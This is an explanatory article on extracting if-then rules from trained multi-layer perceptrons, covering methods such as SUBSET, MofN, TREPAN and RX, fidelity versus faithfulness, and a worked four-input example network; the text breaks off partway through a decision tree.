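# Extracting rules from the weights and activations of multi-layer perceptrons, and why the rules only approximate the network

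## What a multi-layer perceptron computes and what it means to extract rules from it

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then rules that describe how its answers depend on its inputs. The classic target is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network that passes numbers through successive layers of small arithmetic units to produce an answer. An MLP can sort patients into sick and healthy with good accuracy, but what it has learned is stored in numerical settings, often thousands of them. A doctor can't question a diagnosis by reading those numbers, but could question a rule such as "if these two findings are present, then heart disease". Demand for such rules is strongest where a person has to answer for the decision. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) lists healthcare, finance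 and law as examples.

The extracted rules usually only approximate the network, because a list of rules that matches all of its outputs tends to be too long to read. Even rules that match every output can misdescribe the arithmetic that produced it.

### Units, layers and activations

The input layer of an MLP holds the features of the case at hand, one number per unit. Every unit after that does two small calculations. It multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation:

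z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias

The unit then applies a fixed non-linear function to z and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the bias as the unit's predisposition towards a high or low activation before any signal arrives.

Two non-linear functions matter most here. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(−6) is about 0.002, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is about 0.88. A sigmoid unit therefore resembles a switch that turns on gradually, almost off when z is well below zero and almost on when z is well above it. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs 0 when z is negative and z itself when z is positive. It has no maximum output, so it is less like a switch, but its graph is made of two straight pieces, which makes exact calculation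 much easier.

Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Without them, a network can only draw a straight boundary between its classes (a flat one when there are many features). A training algorithm, usually backpropagation, sets the weights and biases by comparing the network's output with the correct answers on a set of examples and adjusting each weight and bias slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network outputs one or more numbers, and a convention such as "yes if the output is above 0.5" or "the class whose output unit has the highest activation" turns them into a class.

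### An example network

A network with four inputs and two hidden units is small enough to write out in full. Its weights are hand-picked, not trained. Call it the example network. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1, and

- h1 = σ(4a + 4b + 1.5c + 1.5d − 6)
- h2 = σ(4c + 4d − 6)
- the answer is yes when 6·h1 − 4·h2 − 1.5 is above 0, and no otherwise.

Since a and b have equal weights everywhere, and so do c and d, the output depends only on how many of a and b are 1 and how many of c and d are 1. Each count can be 0, 1 or 2, so nine rows cover all 16 possible inputs.

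| Ones among a, b | Ones among c, d | Number of inputs | Pre-activation of h1 | h1 | Pre-activation of h2 | h2 | 6·h1 − 4·h2 − 1.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.002 | −6 | 0.002 | −1.50 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −4.5 | 0.011 | −2 | 0.119 | −1.91 | no |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.047 | 2 | 0.881 | −4.74 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.119 | −6 | 0.002 | −0.79 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.378 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.29 | yes |
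| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.64 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 | −6 | 0.002 | 3.77 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.971 | −2 | 0.119 | 3.85 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.94 | yes |

The answer is yes on the 8 of 16 inputs where either a and b are both 1, or exactly one of a and b is 1 and exactly one of c and d is 1.

When a = 1 and the other three inputs are 0, the output sum is −0.79, so the answer is no. Setting c to 1 as well raises the sum to 0.29, and the answer becomes yes. If d is then also set to 1, h1 rises again, which adds 2.12 to the sum, but h2 rises by more, which subtracts 3.05, and the answer goes back to no. Whether d counts for or against a yes therefore depends on the other inputs. It turns a no into a yes when a = 1 and b = c = 0, but a yes into a no when a = c = 1 and b = 0. Craven argues that networks are hard to read partly because the effect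 of one feature may depend on the values of others and so can't be determined in isolation.

The same four inputs show why the network needs its hidden layer. With each input written as (a, b, c, d), the answer is yes on (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1), and no on (1,0,0,0) and (1,0,1,1). Both pairs add up to (2,0,1,1), so any weighted sum of the features has the same total for each pair. Therefore, no single cut-off can have both yes inputs above it and both no inputs at or below it.

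### What counts as a rule

Ciatto and colleagues define extraction as an algorithm that takes a trained predictor and produces symbolic knowledge reflecting its behaviour with high fidelity. Because the predictor is already trained, this kind of extraction is post-hoc and describes the network as it stands. The alternative is to shape the network during training so that rules are easier to extract, which El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, call an intrinsic design.

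*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) gives the strictest definition of a rule. A rule has a condition on the input and a conclusion about the output, and it holds for a network only if the conclusion is true for every input that meets the condition. Rules in the literature take four main forms.

| Form | Its conditions | An instance for the example network |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | several tests joined by "and", each on one feature | if a = 1 and b = 1, then yes |
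| M-of-N | at least M of N listed tests succeed | if at least 2 of a, b, c, d are 1, then yes |
| Oblique | linear inequalities over several features at once | if 4a + 4b + 1.5c + 1.5d > 6, then h1 is above 0.5 |
| Fuzzy | words of degree such as "high" and "low" | if h1 is high and h2 is low, then yes |

The conjunctive rule in the table holds without exception. The M-of-N rule covers 11 inputs, but the network answers no on three of them, those where c and d are both 1 and at most one of a and b is 1. The M-of-N rule is compact, since expressing "at least 2 of 4" with conjunctive rules would take six, one for each pair. Some authors also allow "exactly M" and "at most M". The oblique rule is exact because it is the definition of h1 rearranged, but a reader has to compute a sum to apply it. The fuzzy rule is the easiest to read but the least precise, because someone still has to decide what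 "high" means. Wurm handles this by translating fuzzy rules into statements about direction, such as "if this feature goes up and that one goes down, the output does not fall".

For a network with discrete inputs and discrete classes, an exact set of rules always exists. Craven points out that the number of possible inputs is finite, so at worst one can write a rule for each. For the example network that means 16 rules, and merging them brings the yes answers down to five:

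- if a and b, then yes
- if a and c and not d, then yes
- if a and d and not c, then yes
- if b and c and not d, then yes
- if b and d and not c, then yes

Any other input gets a "no". Five rules are easy to read, but a network with 30 binary inputs has more than a billion possible inputs, and its rules may not merge into such a short list.

### Looking inside the network or only at its answers

Methods differ in how much of the network they use. A decompositional method writes rules for the individual units and then combines them. On the example network, it would express h1 in terms of a, b, c and d, h2 in terms of c and d, and the answer in terms of h1 and h2, then substitute until only the inputs remain. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that this procedure assumes each hidden unit behaves like a true-or-false variable and stands for something meaningful. In the table, h1 doesn't fully meet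 the first condition, because its value is 0.378, neither on nor off, on four of the eight yes inputs. In larger networks, units may not meet the second condition either, since a concept often corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units, and each unit takes part in many concepts.

A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and fits rules to pairs of inputs and outputs. The standard example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN generates as many artificial inputs as it needs, labels them with the network, and grows a decision tree whose branching tests can be M-of-N conditions. It always expands the branch with the most agreement left to gain, measured as the share of inputs that reach the branch times the share of those on which the tree and network differ. It stops at a preset size to keep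 the tree readable.

TREPAN doesn't examine the network's weights or activations, so it works on any classifier that can label an input. This is also a limitation, because given the same queries, a pedagogical method such as TREPAN produces the same rules for any two networks that give the same answers, even if they compute those answers differently.

Eclectic methods combine the approaches. They use the network's internals but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. DEDEC, as Duch describes it in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, uses the input weights to rank the features by importance, then learns rules from the cases using only the important ones.

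### Fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share on which the rules, or the network, give the true answer. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes them as

fidelity = 1 − Prob(rules ≠ network)

accuracy = 1 − Prob(rules ≠ truth)

with the probabilities taken over a test set. Counting all 16 inputs of the example network equally, the rule "yes if a and b, otherwise no" has a fidelity of 12/16, or 75%. "Yes if at least 2 of the four, otherwise no" does slightly better at 13/16, and the five conjunctive rules reach 16/16.

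Accuracy is measured against the correct answers for the task, which don't depend on the network. If the correct answer is yes exactly when a and b are both 1, the network's accuracy is only 75%, while the rule "yes if a and b, otherwise no" has 100% accuracy and 75% fidelity. Raising the rule's fidelity to 100% would lower its accuracy to 75%. Zhou concludes that someone who wants a good readable classifier should judge the rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should judge them by fidelity and ignore accuracy, because rules that outperform the network do not show how it works.

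Comprehensibility means how easily a person can understand the rules, and researchers nearly always measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each. By that measure, the five exact rules, with 14 conditions in total, are much less comprehensible than the single rule with two. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that comprehensibility is hard to measure, so they count the nodes and symbols in their trees instead. They report all three measures for their heart-disease experiment. The networks classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the TREPAN trees 81.8%. The TREPAN trees had a fidelity of 94.1% and an average of about 12 internal nodes. Trees that the standard C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the data were larger and only 71.0% accurate.

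The five rules above were extracted post hoc, and they match the network exactly. A fidelity gap arises when we want short rules, or when the input space is too large to check every input. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) therefore goes too far in attributing an "irreducible fidelity gap" to post-hoc extraction as such.

Faithfulness, unlike all of these, is the degree to which the rules describe the steps by which the network reaches its answer. The literature uses the term inconsistently. For explanations that can simulate a model's output, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness as how well they approximate that output, which is the same as fidelity. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) reserves the word for explanations that represent the actual process behind a prediction, and criticizes existing tests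 for examining only outputs. The narrower definition is more helpful because rules can match a network's outputs without describing how it computes them.

The five exact rules have 100% fidelity, but they can still mislead a reader about how the network computes its output. For the input with all four features at 1, the only rule that applies is "if a and b, then yes", so a reader would naturally miss the large effect of c and d. Switching c and d from 0 to 1 while a and b stay at 1 raises h2 from 0.002 to 0.881 and lowers the output sum from 3.77 to 0.94, which removes three quarters of the margin. If the constant in the output sum were changed from −1.5 to −2.5, the input with four ones would flip to no, while the input with only a and b at 1 would stay a yes. The rule gives no sign of this difference. The other four rules mislead in another way. Together they test whether exactly one of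 c and d is 1, but no unit in the network computes that. Both hidden units rise as c and d switch on, and the "exactly one" pattern appears only when the output subtracts one from the other.

The rule "if a and b, then yes" is true as a statement about the network's answers, but not necessarily about how the network computes them. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) makes the same distinction for explanations in general, since one can derive the correct decision from an explanation that leaves out features the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem.

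### History of the field

Work on rule extraction began in 1988. Zhou traces it to Gallant, who built expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base and needed a way to explain their inferences. In the same year, Saito and Nakano searched a medical diagnosis network for conjunctive rules. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified the methods that followed by the form of the rules, the use of the network's internals, the quality of the result, the computation required and the portability to other networks. Most later surveys kept its division into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods. Activity declined after the 1990s and revived once deep learning made opaque models common. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the decline may have been due to waning interest in neural networks themselves. Their review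 found 89 papers describing 81 distinct methods. Of these, 78 explain a whole network and three explain a single decision, and most suit networks with no more than three hidden layers. Ciatto and colleagues count 132 methods, but they also include methods for other kinds of predictor. More recently, *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports rules with 94% accuracy from a network with 96.3% accuracy. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules from language models fine-tuned as classifiers, with at least 90% fidelity on three of its six tasks using 16 variables.

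## Finding the rules of a single unit from its weights

A decompositional method first uses a single unit's weights and bias to work out which combinations of inputs switch it on.

### Treating a unit as a switch

Most early methods assume that every unit in a trained network is either on, with an activation near 1, or off, with an activation near 0. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, considered this a mild assumption because a slight change to the sigmoid makes it behave almost like a step function.

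Under this assumption, each input to a unit contributes either its whole weight or nothing. The unit is on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. In the example network, h2 has a bias of −6, so its threshold is 6. Its inputs c and d each have a weight of 4. Either one alone falls short of the threshold, but together they add up to 8, so the on/off rule for h2 is "c and d".

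Extraction then becomes a search for sets of inputs that keep the weighted sum above the threshold, whatever the values of the remaining inputs. The remaining inputs matter because any with a negative weight can lower the sum.

The signs of the weights reduce the number of rules to search. Activations are never negative, so an input with a positive weight can only help switch the unit on, and a rule for switching the unit on never has to include the absence of that input as a condition. Likewise, it never has to include the presence of an input with a negative weight. Craven and Shavlik calculate the reduction in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*. Each of n binary features can appear in a conjunctive rule as it is, negated, or not at all, which makes 3ⁿ possible rules. The signs eliminate one of the three options for each feature, which leaves 2ⁿ. For 20 features, that is about a million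 rules instead of 3.5 billion.

Some units can't be treated as simply on or off. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes a network that Bochereau and Bourgine trained to choose the first call in a game of bridge. They separated its hidden units into "hard" ones, which they could treat as 0 or 1, and "soft" ones, which they could not. The input to one soft unit rose and fell with the number of points in the hand, and an on/off rule would reduce that count to "many points" or "few points".

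### SUBSET and its cost

Towell and Shavlik gave the name SUBSET to the most direct search, which Saito and Nakano and then Fu had already used in similar forms. The simplest version tries every single input, then every pair, then every triple, and so on. It keeps each set that is sufficient to switch the unit on and finally deletes any rule that a shorter one makes redundant. The version that Towell and Shavlik ran treats positive and negative weights separately. For each hidden and output unit, it does the following:

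1. Find sets of positively weighted inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold.
2. For each of these sets, find the smallest groups of negatively weighted inputs that could cancel the excess over the threshold.
3. Write a rule that switches the unit on if the whole positive set is active and none of the cancelling groups is fully active.

In an example from Craven and Shavlik, a unit has five inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold of 9. Together, x1 and x2 contribute 10, as do x1 and x3. An active x5 would subtract 4 and bring either total below the threshold, so the rules have to exclude it: "x1 and x2 and not x5" and "x1 and x3 and not x5". All three positive inputs together contribute 14, which stays above the threshold even if x5 is active, so the rule "x1 and x2 and x3" needs no condition on x5.

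Each additional input doubles the number of sets. Ordering the inputs by weight shortens the search somewhat, but the worst case is still exponential. In the unit above, x1 has the largest weight and can't reach 9 alone, so no other single input can either, and the search can start with pairs.

Saito and Nakano made the search feasible by limiting the number of conditions in a rule and considering only combinations that occurred in the training data. With 20 features and at most four conditions, there are 87,441 possible conjunctive rules, or 6,196 if the signs of the weights determine which features to negate. Even with a limit of four conditions, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units.

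In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, Fu (1991) introduced the KT algorithm, which also limits the depth of the search. It finds both confirming rules, which give conditions that guarantee a unit is on, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions that guarantee it is off. For h1 in the example network, "not a and not b" is a disconfirming rule, because c and d can contribute at most 3 towards a threshold of 6. Fu tested the algorithm on a network that detected wind shear from infrared sensors.

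Gallant had avoided the exhaustive search by explaining one case at a time. In Baron's description, the procedure lists the inputs that pushed a unit towards its current value and sorts them by weight. It then adds them to the rule one by one until their combined weight exceeds that of all the inputs left out, so those inputs can no longer reverse the result. Doctors found the rules reasonable, but each one explains a single case and gives little information about what else would switch the unit on.

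A fixed limit on rule length is hard to choose. Towell and Shavlik estimated that one of their DNA problems could need a limit so high that the search would cover more than 100,000 sets, and they capped the number of rules per unit instead. With a cap, the search may miss some sets. If it misses a positive set, the rules will leave out cases in which the unit is on. If it misses a cancelling group, a rule will wrongly predict that the unit is on in some cases.

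### MofN

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of SUBSET's rules were similar. For one unit, it produced four rules, each requiring a different three of the same four conditions. A single M-of-N rule, "at least 3 of these 4", replaces them all. Their second algorithm, MofN, has six steps and looks for such rules directly by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable.

1. **Cluster.** Put each of the unit's weights in a cluster of its own and keep merging the two closest clusters, until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
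2. **Average.** Replace every weight in a cluster with the cluster's mean.
3. **Eliminate.** Remove clusters that can never change whether the unit passes its threshold. Then go through the training examples and set each remaining cluster's contribution to zero in turn. If this never switches the unit on or off, remove the cluster too.
4. **Optimize.** Freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, using a steeper sigmoid so that the units come closer to on/off behaviour.
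5. **Extract.** Write the unit as an inequality that counts how many inputs in each cluster are true, multiplies the counts by the cluster weights and compares the total with the threshold.
6. **Simplify.** Where possible, replace the inequality with rules that contain no weights.

An earlier paper, Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, gives an example of the third step. A unit has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. After averaging, three inputs (A, C and F) have weights of 6.1 and the other four have weights of 1.1. Two large weights exceed the threshold (12.2), but one large weight with all four small ones does not (10.5). The small weights therefore never make a difference, and the unit reduces to "at least 2 of A, C, F".

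The sixth step is more interesting when two clusters survive. In Towell and Shavlik's example, the unit is on when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

Two items from the first group give 10.2, which is enough. One item from the first group gives 5.1 and needs two from the second to reach 12.1, since one would bring it only to 8.6. With nothing from the first group, all three items from the second are necessary, and they give 10.5. So the inequality becomes three rules:

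- at least 2 of B, C, D, E
- at least 1 of B, C, D, E and at least 2 of X, Y, Z
- X and Y and Z

Without M-of-N conditions, the same unit would take 19 conjunctive rules (6 + 12 + 1). The simplification is exact, but the result isn't always short. When an inequality would turn into more than five rules, MofN keeps the inequality, and the reader has to do the arithmetic.

Clustering also makes the search faster, since it runs over a few clusters instead of all the weights. Towell and Shavlik estimate that the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially. However, the weights have to fall into clusters. Towell and Shavlik made this likely by building their networks from existing rules, and they list the need for such networks as the first limitation of the method.

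### Matching a unit to the nearest template

Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, define a template for each M-of-N rule, which is the ideal set of weights for a unit that follows that rule. In the template, each of the rule's N conditions has a weight of +p, or −p if the condition is negated, and every other weight is 0. The bias depends on M and N. Their method finds the template closest to the unit's actual weights and reads off the rule.

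A unit with k inputs has 2k·3ᵏ⁻¹ possible M-of-N templates, which is 393,660 for 10 inputs and more than 46 billion for 20, far too many to try them all. But if false and true are coded as −1 and +1, most of them can't be the closest match to the unit. For a given N, the best template always uses the N inputs with the largest weights, ignoring sign, and the sign of the unit's bias rules out about half the values of M. That leaves 30 templates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20.

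With this coding, the template's bias is (1 + N − 2M)p, which puts the switching point halfway between M − 1 and M true conditions. The value of p that brings a template closest to the real weights has an exact formula:

p = (sum of the N largest weights, ignoring sign + (1 + N − 2M) × bias) / (N + (1 + N − 2M)²)

The extraction error is the squared distance that remains, divided by the squared length of the unit's own weight vector (bias included). A large extraction error gives some warning of a bad fit. So does a small p, which means that the unit operates in the gradual part of its sigmoid, where the on/off assumption is weakest.

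Keeping the rules this simple can reduce accuracy. In recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the networks classified 94.2% of test cases correctly and the rules 87.6%. Alexander and Mozer print a one-line rule for this task, which requires at least 5 of 13 listed nucleotides. On two other datasets, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. They scored 95.9% to the networks' 95.7% at predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, and 95.2% to the networks' 95.8% at diagnosing breast tumours.

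### The search on the example network

For h1, the weights of a and b are 4 each, those of c and d are 1.5 each, and the threshold is 6. SUBSET finds the rule "a and b, or either of them with both c and d", because the weights in these combinations add up to 8 and 7. The rule for h2 is again "c and d".

The output unit has a threshold of 1.5 and weights of 6 from h1 and −4 from h2. An active h1 exceeds the threshold by 4.5, and h2 can subtract only 4. The output therefore equals h1 regardless of h2, so the rule for h1 is also the rule for the output. This rule matches the network on 10 of the 16 inputs.

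Ignoring the two small weights of h1 reduces the rule to "a and b". This describes h1 less accurately, but it matches the network's answers on 12 inputs. The reason lies in the two inputs where exactly one of a and b is 1 and both c and d are 1. On these inputs, the activations of h1 and h2 are 0.731 and 0.881, and the output sum is −0.64, a no. The on/off assumption rounds both activations up to 1, which adds 1.61 to the sum through h1 but subtracts only 0.48 through h2, turning the no into a yes. Dropping the small weights cancels this error with an opposite one, since h1 now counts as off and the answer returns to no.

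Whether MofN would drop those weights depends on the training data. The first test in step 3 keeps the cluster of c and d because it can raise h1 from 4 to 7, past the threshold. The second test removes the cluster if the training set contains neither of those two inputs.

If the cluster stays, retraining the biases can have a larger effect. For example, lowering the threshold of h1 from 6 to 5 would change the rule to "a and b, or one of them with at least one of c and d". h1 would then count as on for the four inputs with exactly one 1 in each pair, although its real activation there is only 0.378. The network's output for those inputs is still yes, because 0.378 times a weight of 6 puts the output over its threshold, so the rules would now match the network on 14 of the 16 inputs.

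To use template matching instead, we convert the network to −1/+1 coding, which changes the weights of h1 to 2, 2, 0.75 and 0.75 and its bias to −0.5. The closest template is "at least 2 of a, b, c", with an extraction error of 20%. Replacing c with d would fit equally well because their weights are equal. The template for h2 fits perfectly, and the closest one for the output is "h1 and not h2", with an error of 24%.

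| How the rules treat h1 | Resulting rule for yes | Inputs where h1 is correctly on or off (above or below 0.5) | Inputs where the answer matches the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, original threshold | a and b, or one of them with both c and d | 16 | 10 |
| Small weights dropped | a and b | 14 | 12 |
| All weights, threshold lowered to 5 | a and b, or one of them with at least one of c and d | 12 | 14 |
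| Nearest template | at least 2 of a, b, c, but not both c and d | 14 | 13 |

In the first three rows, where the rest of the network stays the same, fidelity rises as the description of h1 gets worse. The weights were picked by hand, so these rows don't show how often this happens in trained networks.

### The 1993 experiments on DNA

Towell and Shavlik compared SUBSET and MofN on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognize promoters in a set of 106 DNA sequences of 57 nucleotides each, half of them promoters. The second was to recognize splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the parts it cuts out. Each of these sequences had 60 nucleotides and belonged to one of three classes: a boundary from kept to removed DNA, a boundary in the other direction, or neither. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 examples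 at random from a set of 3,190.

A program called KBANN set the networks' initial weights from rules in the biological literature, instead of at random. It created a unit for each conclusion, with large weights for the conditions that the rules mentioned and small weights for other links that might become useful during training. The starting rules were poor classifiers. On promoters they rejected every sequence, which gave 50% accuracy, and on splice junctions they reached 61%. Backpropagation then adjusted the weights. The hidden units had names from the start, such as "minus35" for a site where an enzyme binds to the DNA, and the extracted rules kept these names on the assumption that training had not changed what the units stood for.

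Towell and Shavlik measured accuracy with ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the others. On promoters, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The MofN rules were significantly more accurate than the SUBSET rules and three methods that learn or revise rules without a network. Alexander and Mozer give Towell and Shavlik's reported accuracy on this task as 93–96%. On splice junctions, MofN, the networks and two of the other methods did not differ significantly, and SUBSET was much worse.

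SUBSET also produced much larger rule sets than MofN, averaging 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The MofN sets had fewer rules than the biologists' originals and about as many conditions, though this count leaves out any rules that the simplification step adds. For a promoter network trained on all the examples, MofN replaced about 3,000 links with nine rules. Several of these rules were still weighted inequalities, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky". The rules did contain some biology. They ignored the part of the original theory about the twist of the DNA helix, which other learning methods also dropped or rarely used.

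Fidelity, which they measured on the training examples, also favoured MofN.

| Problem | Method | Overall agreement with the network | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

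The figures in the last row are inconsistent, because overall agreement is a weighted average of the other two figures and can't be higher than 0.98. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or they come from different averages. The right-hand column is also based on few cases, since the splice-junction figures imply that the networks were wrong on only about 3% of their training examples.

Still, the gap between the last two columns is large. The promoter task has only two classes, so when the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it, the rules must be right. An agreement of 0.10 therefore means the MofN rules gave the correct answer on about nine in ten of the training examples the network got wrong.

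### Why the rules can beat the network

On splice junctions, the MofN rules had a slightly lower test error than the networks they came from, although the difference was not significant. In Towell and Shavlik's earlier tests, the rules had performed significantly better than the networks on both problems. This seems odd because the rules are a simplified copy of the network and contain no information that the network lacks. The rule language can't explain it either, since a network can express every M-of-N rule and much else.

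Towell and Shavlik attribute the rules' advantage over the networks to overfitting. A network with thousands of links can use many small weights to fit accidental patterns in its training examples. MofN averages the weights and removes the weak clusters, which removes some of those patterns. Two findings support this explanation. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the networks improved but the rules stayed about the same, and the advantage disappeared. Accuracy also fell less from training examples to new ones for the rules than for the networks.

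A further test of the idea used two of the MONK's problems, which are artificial tasks with known rules. Each task covers all 432 combinations of six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. The first has four simple rules, for example "head and body are both round". In the second, the answer is yes if exactly two of the six features have their first listed value. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules with six conditions each, or one rule that combines "at least 2" with "not at least 3".

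For each trial, Towell and Shavlik built a network from a deliberately damaged version of the correct rules, trained it on a small share of the 432 cases, and extracted rules with both methods. They then enlarged the training set until the network and both rule sets classified every case correctly or no cases were left to add. MofN needed fewer examples than the network in all but one of the conditions they plotted. When MofN's rules were perfect but the network was not, the network had classified all its training examples correctly, and its mistakes on other cases came from small weights that MofN had removed. SUBSET, which doesn't remove small weights, usually needed the most examples. Under one kind of damage, it never recovered the first task, although the network reliably learned it from half the cases.

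In seven of the 15 damaged versions of the second task, the networks failed to learn even the training data, and both methods usually failed to recover the correct rules. When the networks did learn the second task, MofN extracted exactly the right rules. Alexander and Mozer also solved both tasks perfectly, without first building the network from rules. In their network for the second task, one hidden unit represented "at least 2" and the other "at least 3".

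Both tasks suit these methods unusually well because the correct answer is a short list of conjunctive or M-of-N rules. The promoter task may suit them too. Towell and Shavlik point out that a promoter works when enough of several possible bonds form between the DNA and a protein, which is close to a naturally occurring M-of-N rule. They say that only tests on a broader range of data could show whether the method works more generally.

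## Turning hidden activations into conditions and joining the layers

Treating each hidden unit as either on or off loses too much information about the example network. With a single cut at 0.5 for each of h1 and h2, no rule based on the on/off values can match the network's output on more than 11 of the 16 inputs, because inputs with different answers share the same on/off combination. For example, both units are off for five inputs with the answer no and four with the answer yes. It is better to cut the activations elsewhere, or in more than one place, and to choose the cuts by recording the units' activations on a set of examples.

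### Clustering the activations

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, chose the cuts by clustering. NeuroRule is a data-mining system that trains a network with one hidden layer, removes as many links as it can without losing much accuracy, and then applies an extraction algorithm called RX:

1. Run the training examples through the network. For each hidden unit, the first activation starts a cluster. Each later activation joins the nearest cluster if it lies within a distance ε of it, and otherwise starts a new one.
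2. Replace every activation with the average of its cluster and check the network's accuracy. If it has dropped too far, reduce ε and go back to step 1.
3. Compute the network's output for every combination of cluster values, and write rules that lead from cluster values to classes.
4. For each cluster value in those rules, write rules that state which inputs produce it.
5. Substitute the second set of rules into the first.

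On the example network, the result depends heavily on ε. If the 16 inputs come in the order of the table in the first section, clustering gives:

| ε | Clusters for h1 | Clusters for h2 | Inputs where the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

At 0.3, the activation 0.731 joins the cluster of the highest values, which has an average of 0.880. Replacing 0.731 with this average is enough to change the output for two inputs from no to yes. At 0.2, 0.731 shares a cluster only with 0.881, and the error disappears.

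Lu and colleagues worked through an artificial task in which age and salary decide whether a person belongs to Group A. People under 40 belong if they earn between 50,000 and 100,000, and two older age groups have their own salary ranges. After pruning, the network had seven inputs, three hidden units and 17 links. Its hidden units used a sigmoid-shaped activation function with outputs from −1 to 1.

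With ε at 0.6, RX found three clusters of activation values for the first hidden unit (−1, 0 and 1), two for the second (0 and 1) and three for the third (−1, 0.24 and 1). Five of the 18 possible combinations gave Group A, and three rules covered them, such as "the second unit is at 0 and the third is at −1". Substituting the inputs produced five rules, one of which could never apply because it required a person to be both under 40 and at least 60. The other four were equivalent to the formula that had generated the data. C4.5, learning directly from the data, produced eight rules for Group A.

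The extracted rules are equivalent to the formula only for people like those in the data. Three of the four rules mention commission, which the formula doesn't use. The rules still match the formula on the data because a person there has no commission exactly when the salary is at least 75,000. For a 65-year-old with a salary of 90,000 and a commission, the rules give Group A and the formula gives Group B.

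The main argument for RX is that its rules can be short and relevant. On a harder task that also involved education, Lu and colleagues obtained five rules for Group A, while C4.5 produced ten, one of which tested the make of the person's car, an irrelevant attribute. However, one of the five RX rules was right for only 78% of the people it assigned to Group A. RX also has no general advantage in accuracy. Across eight such tasks, the pruned networks beat C4.5 on three, lost on four and tied on one. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, found their extracted rules comparable with decision-tree rules in number, length and accuracy, so RX doesn't reliably produce shorter rules.

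RX also needs a small network, because ten hidden units with three clusters each make 59,049 combinations, and a unit with n binary inputs can receive 2ⁿ patterns. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) addresses the second problem by training a new, smaller network for each hidden unit that has too many inputs, using the unit's cluster values as the classes. He prunes the new network in the same way and repeats the process until every hidden unit has few enough inputs to describe.

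### Cutting the activations with decision trees

RX forms its clusters without using the answers and checks accuracy only afterwards. In the example, it gives h1 four clusters, although three intervals are enough. In 2001, Sato and Tsukimoto introduced CRED, which uses decision trees to place the cuts where the answer changes.

Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that uses C4.5 in two steps. First, C4.5 grows a tree that predicts the class from the hidden activations. At each branch, it picks the unit and cut-off that best separate the classes. Then, for each condition in that tree, such as "h1 is above 0.25", C4.5 grows another tree that predicts from the inputs whether the condition holds. Substituting the rules from these trees into the rules from the first tree leaves rules about the inputs alone.

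For the example network, it is enough to cut h1 at 0.25 and 0.8 and h2 at 0.5. The following tree gives the right answer on all 16 inputs:

- h1 ≤ 0.25: no (6 inputs)
- h1 > 0.25
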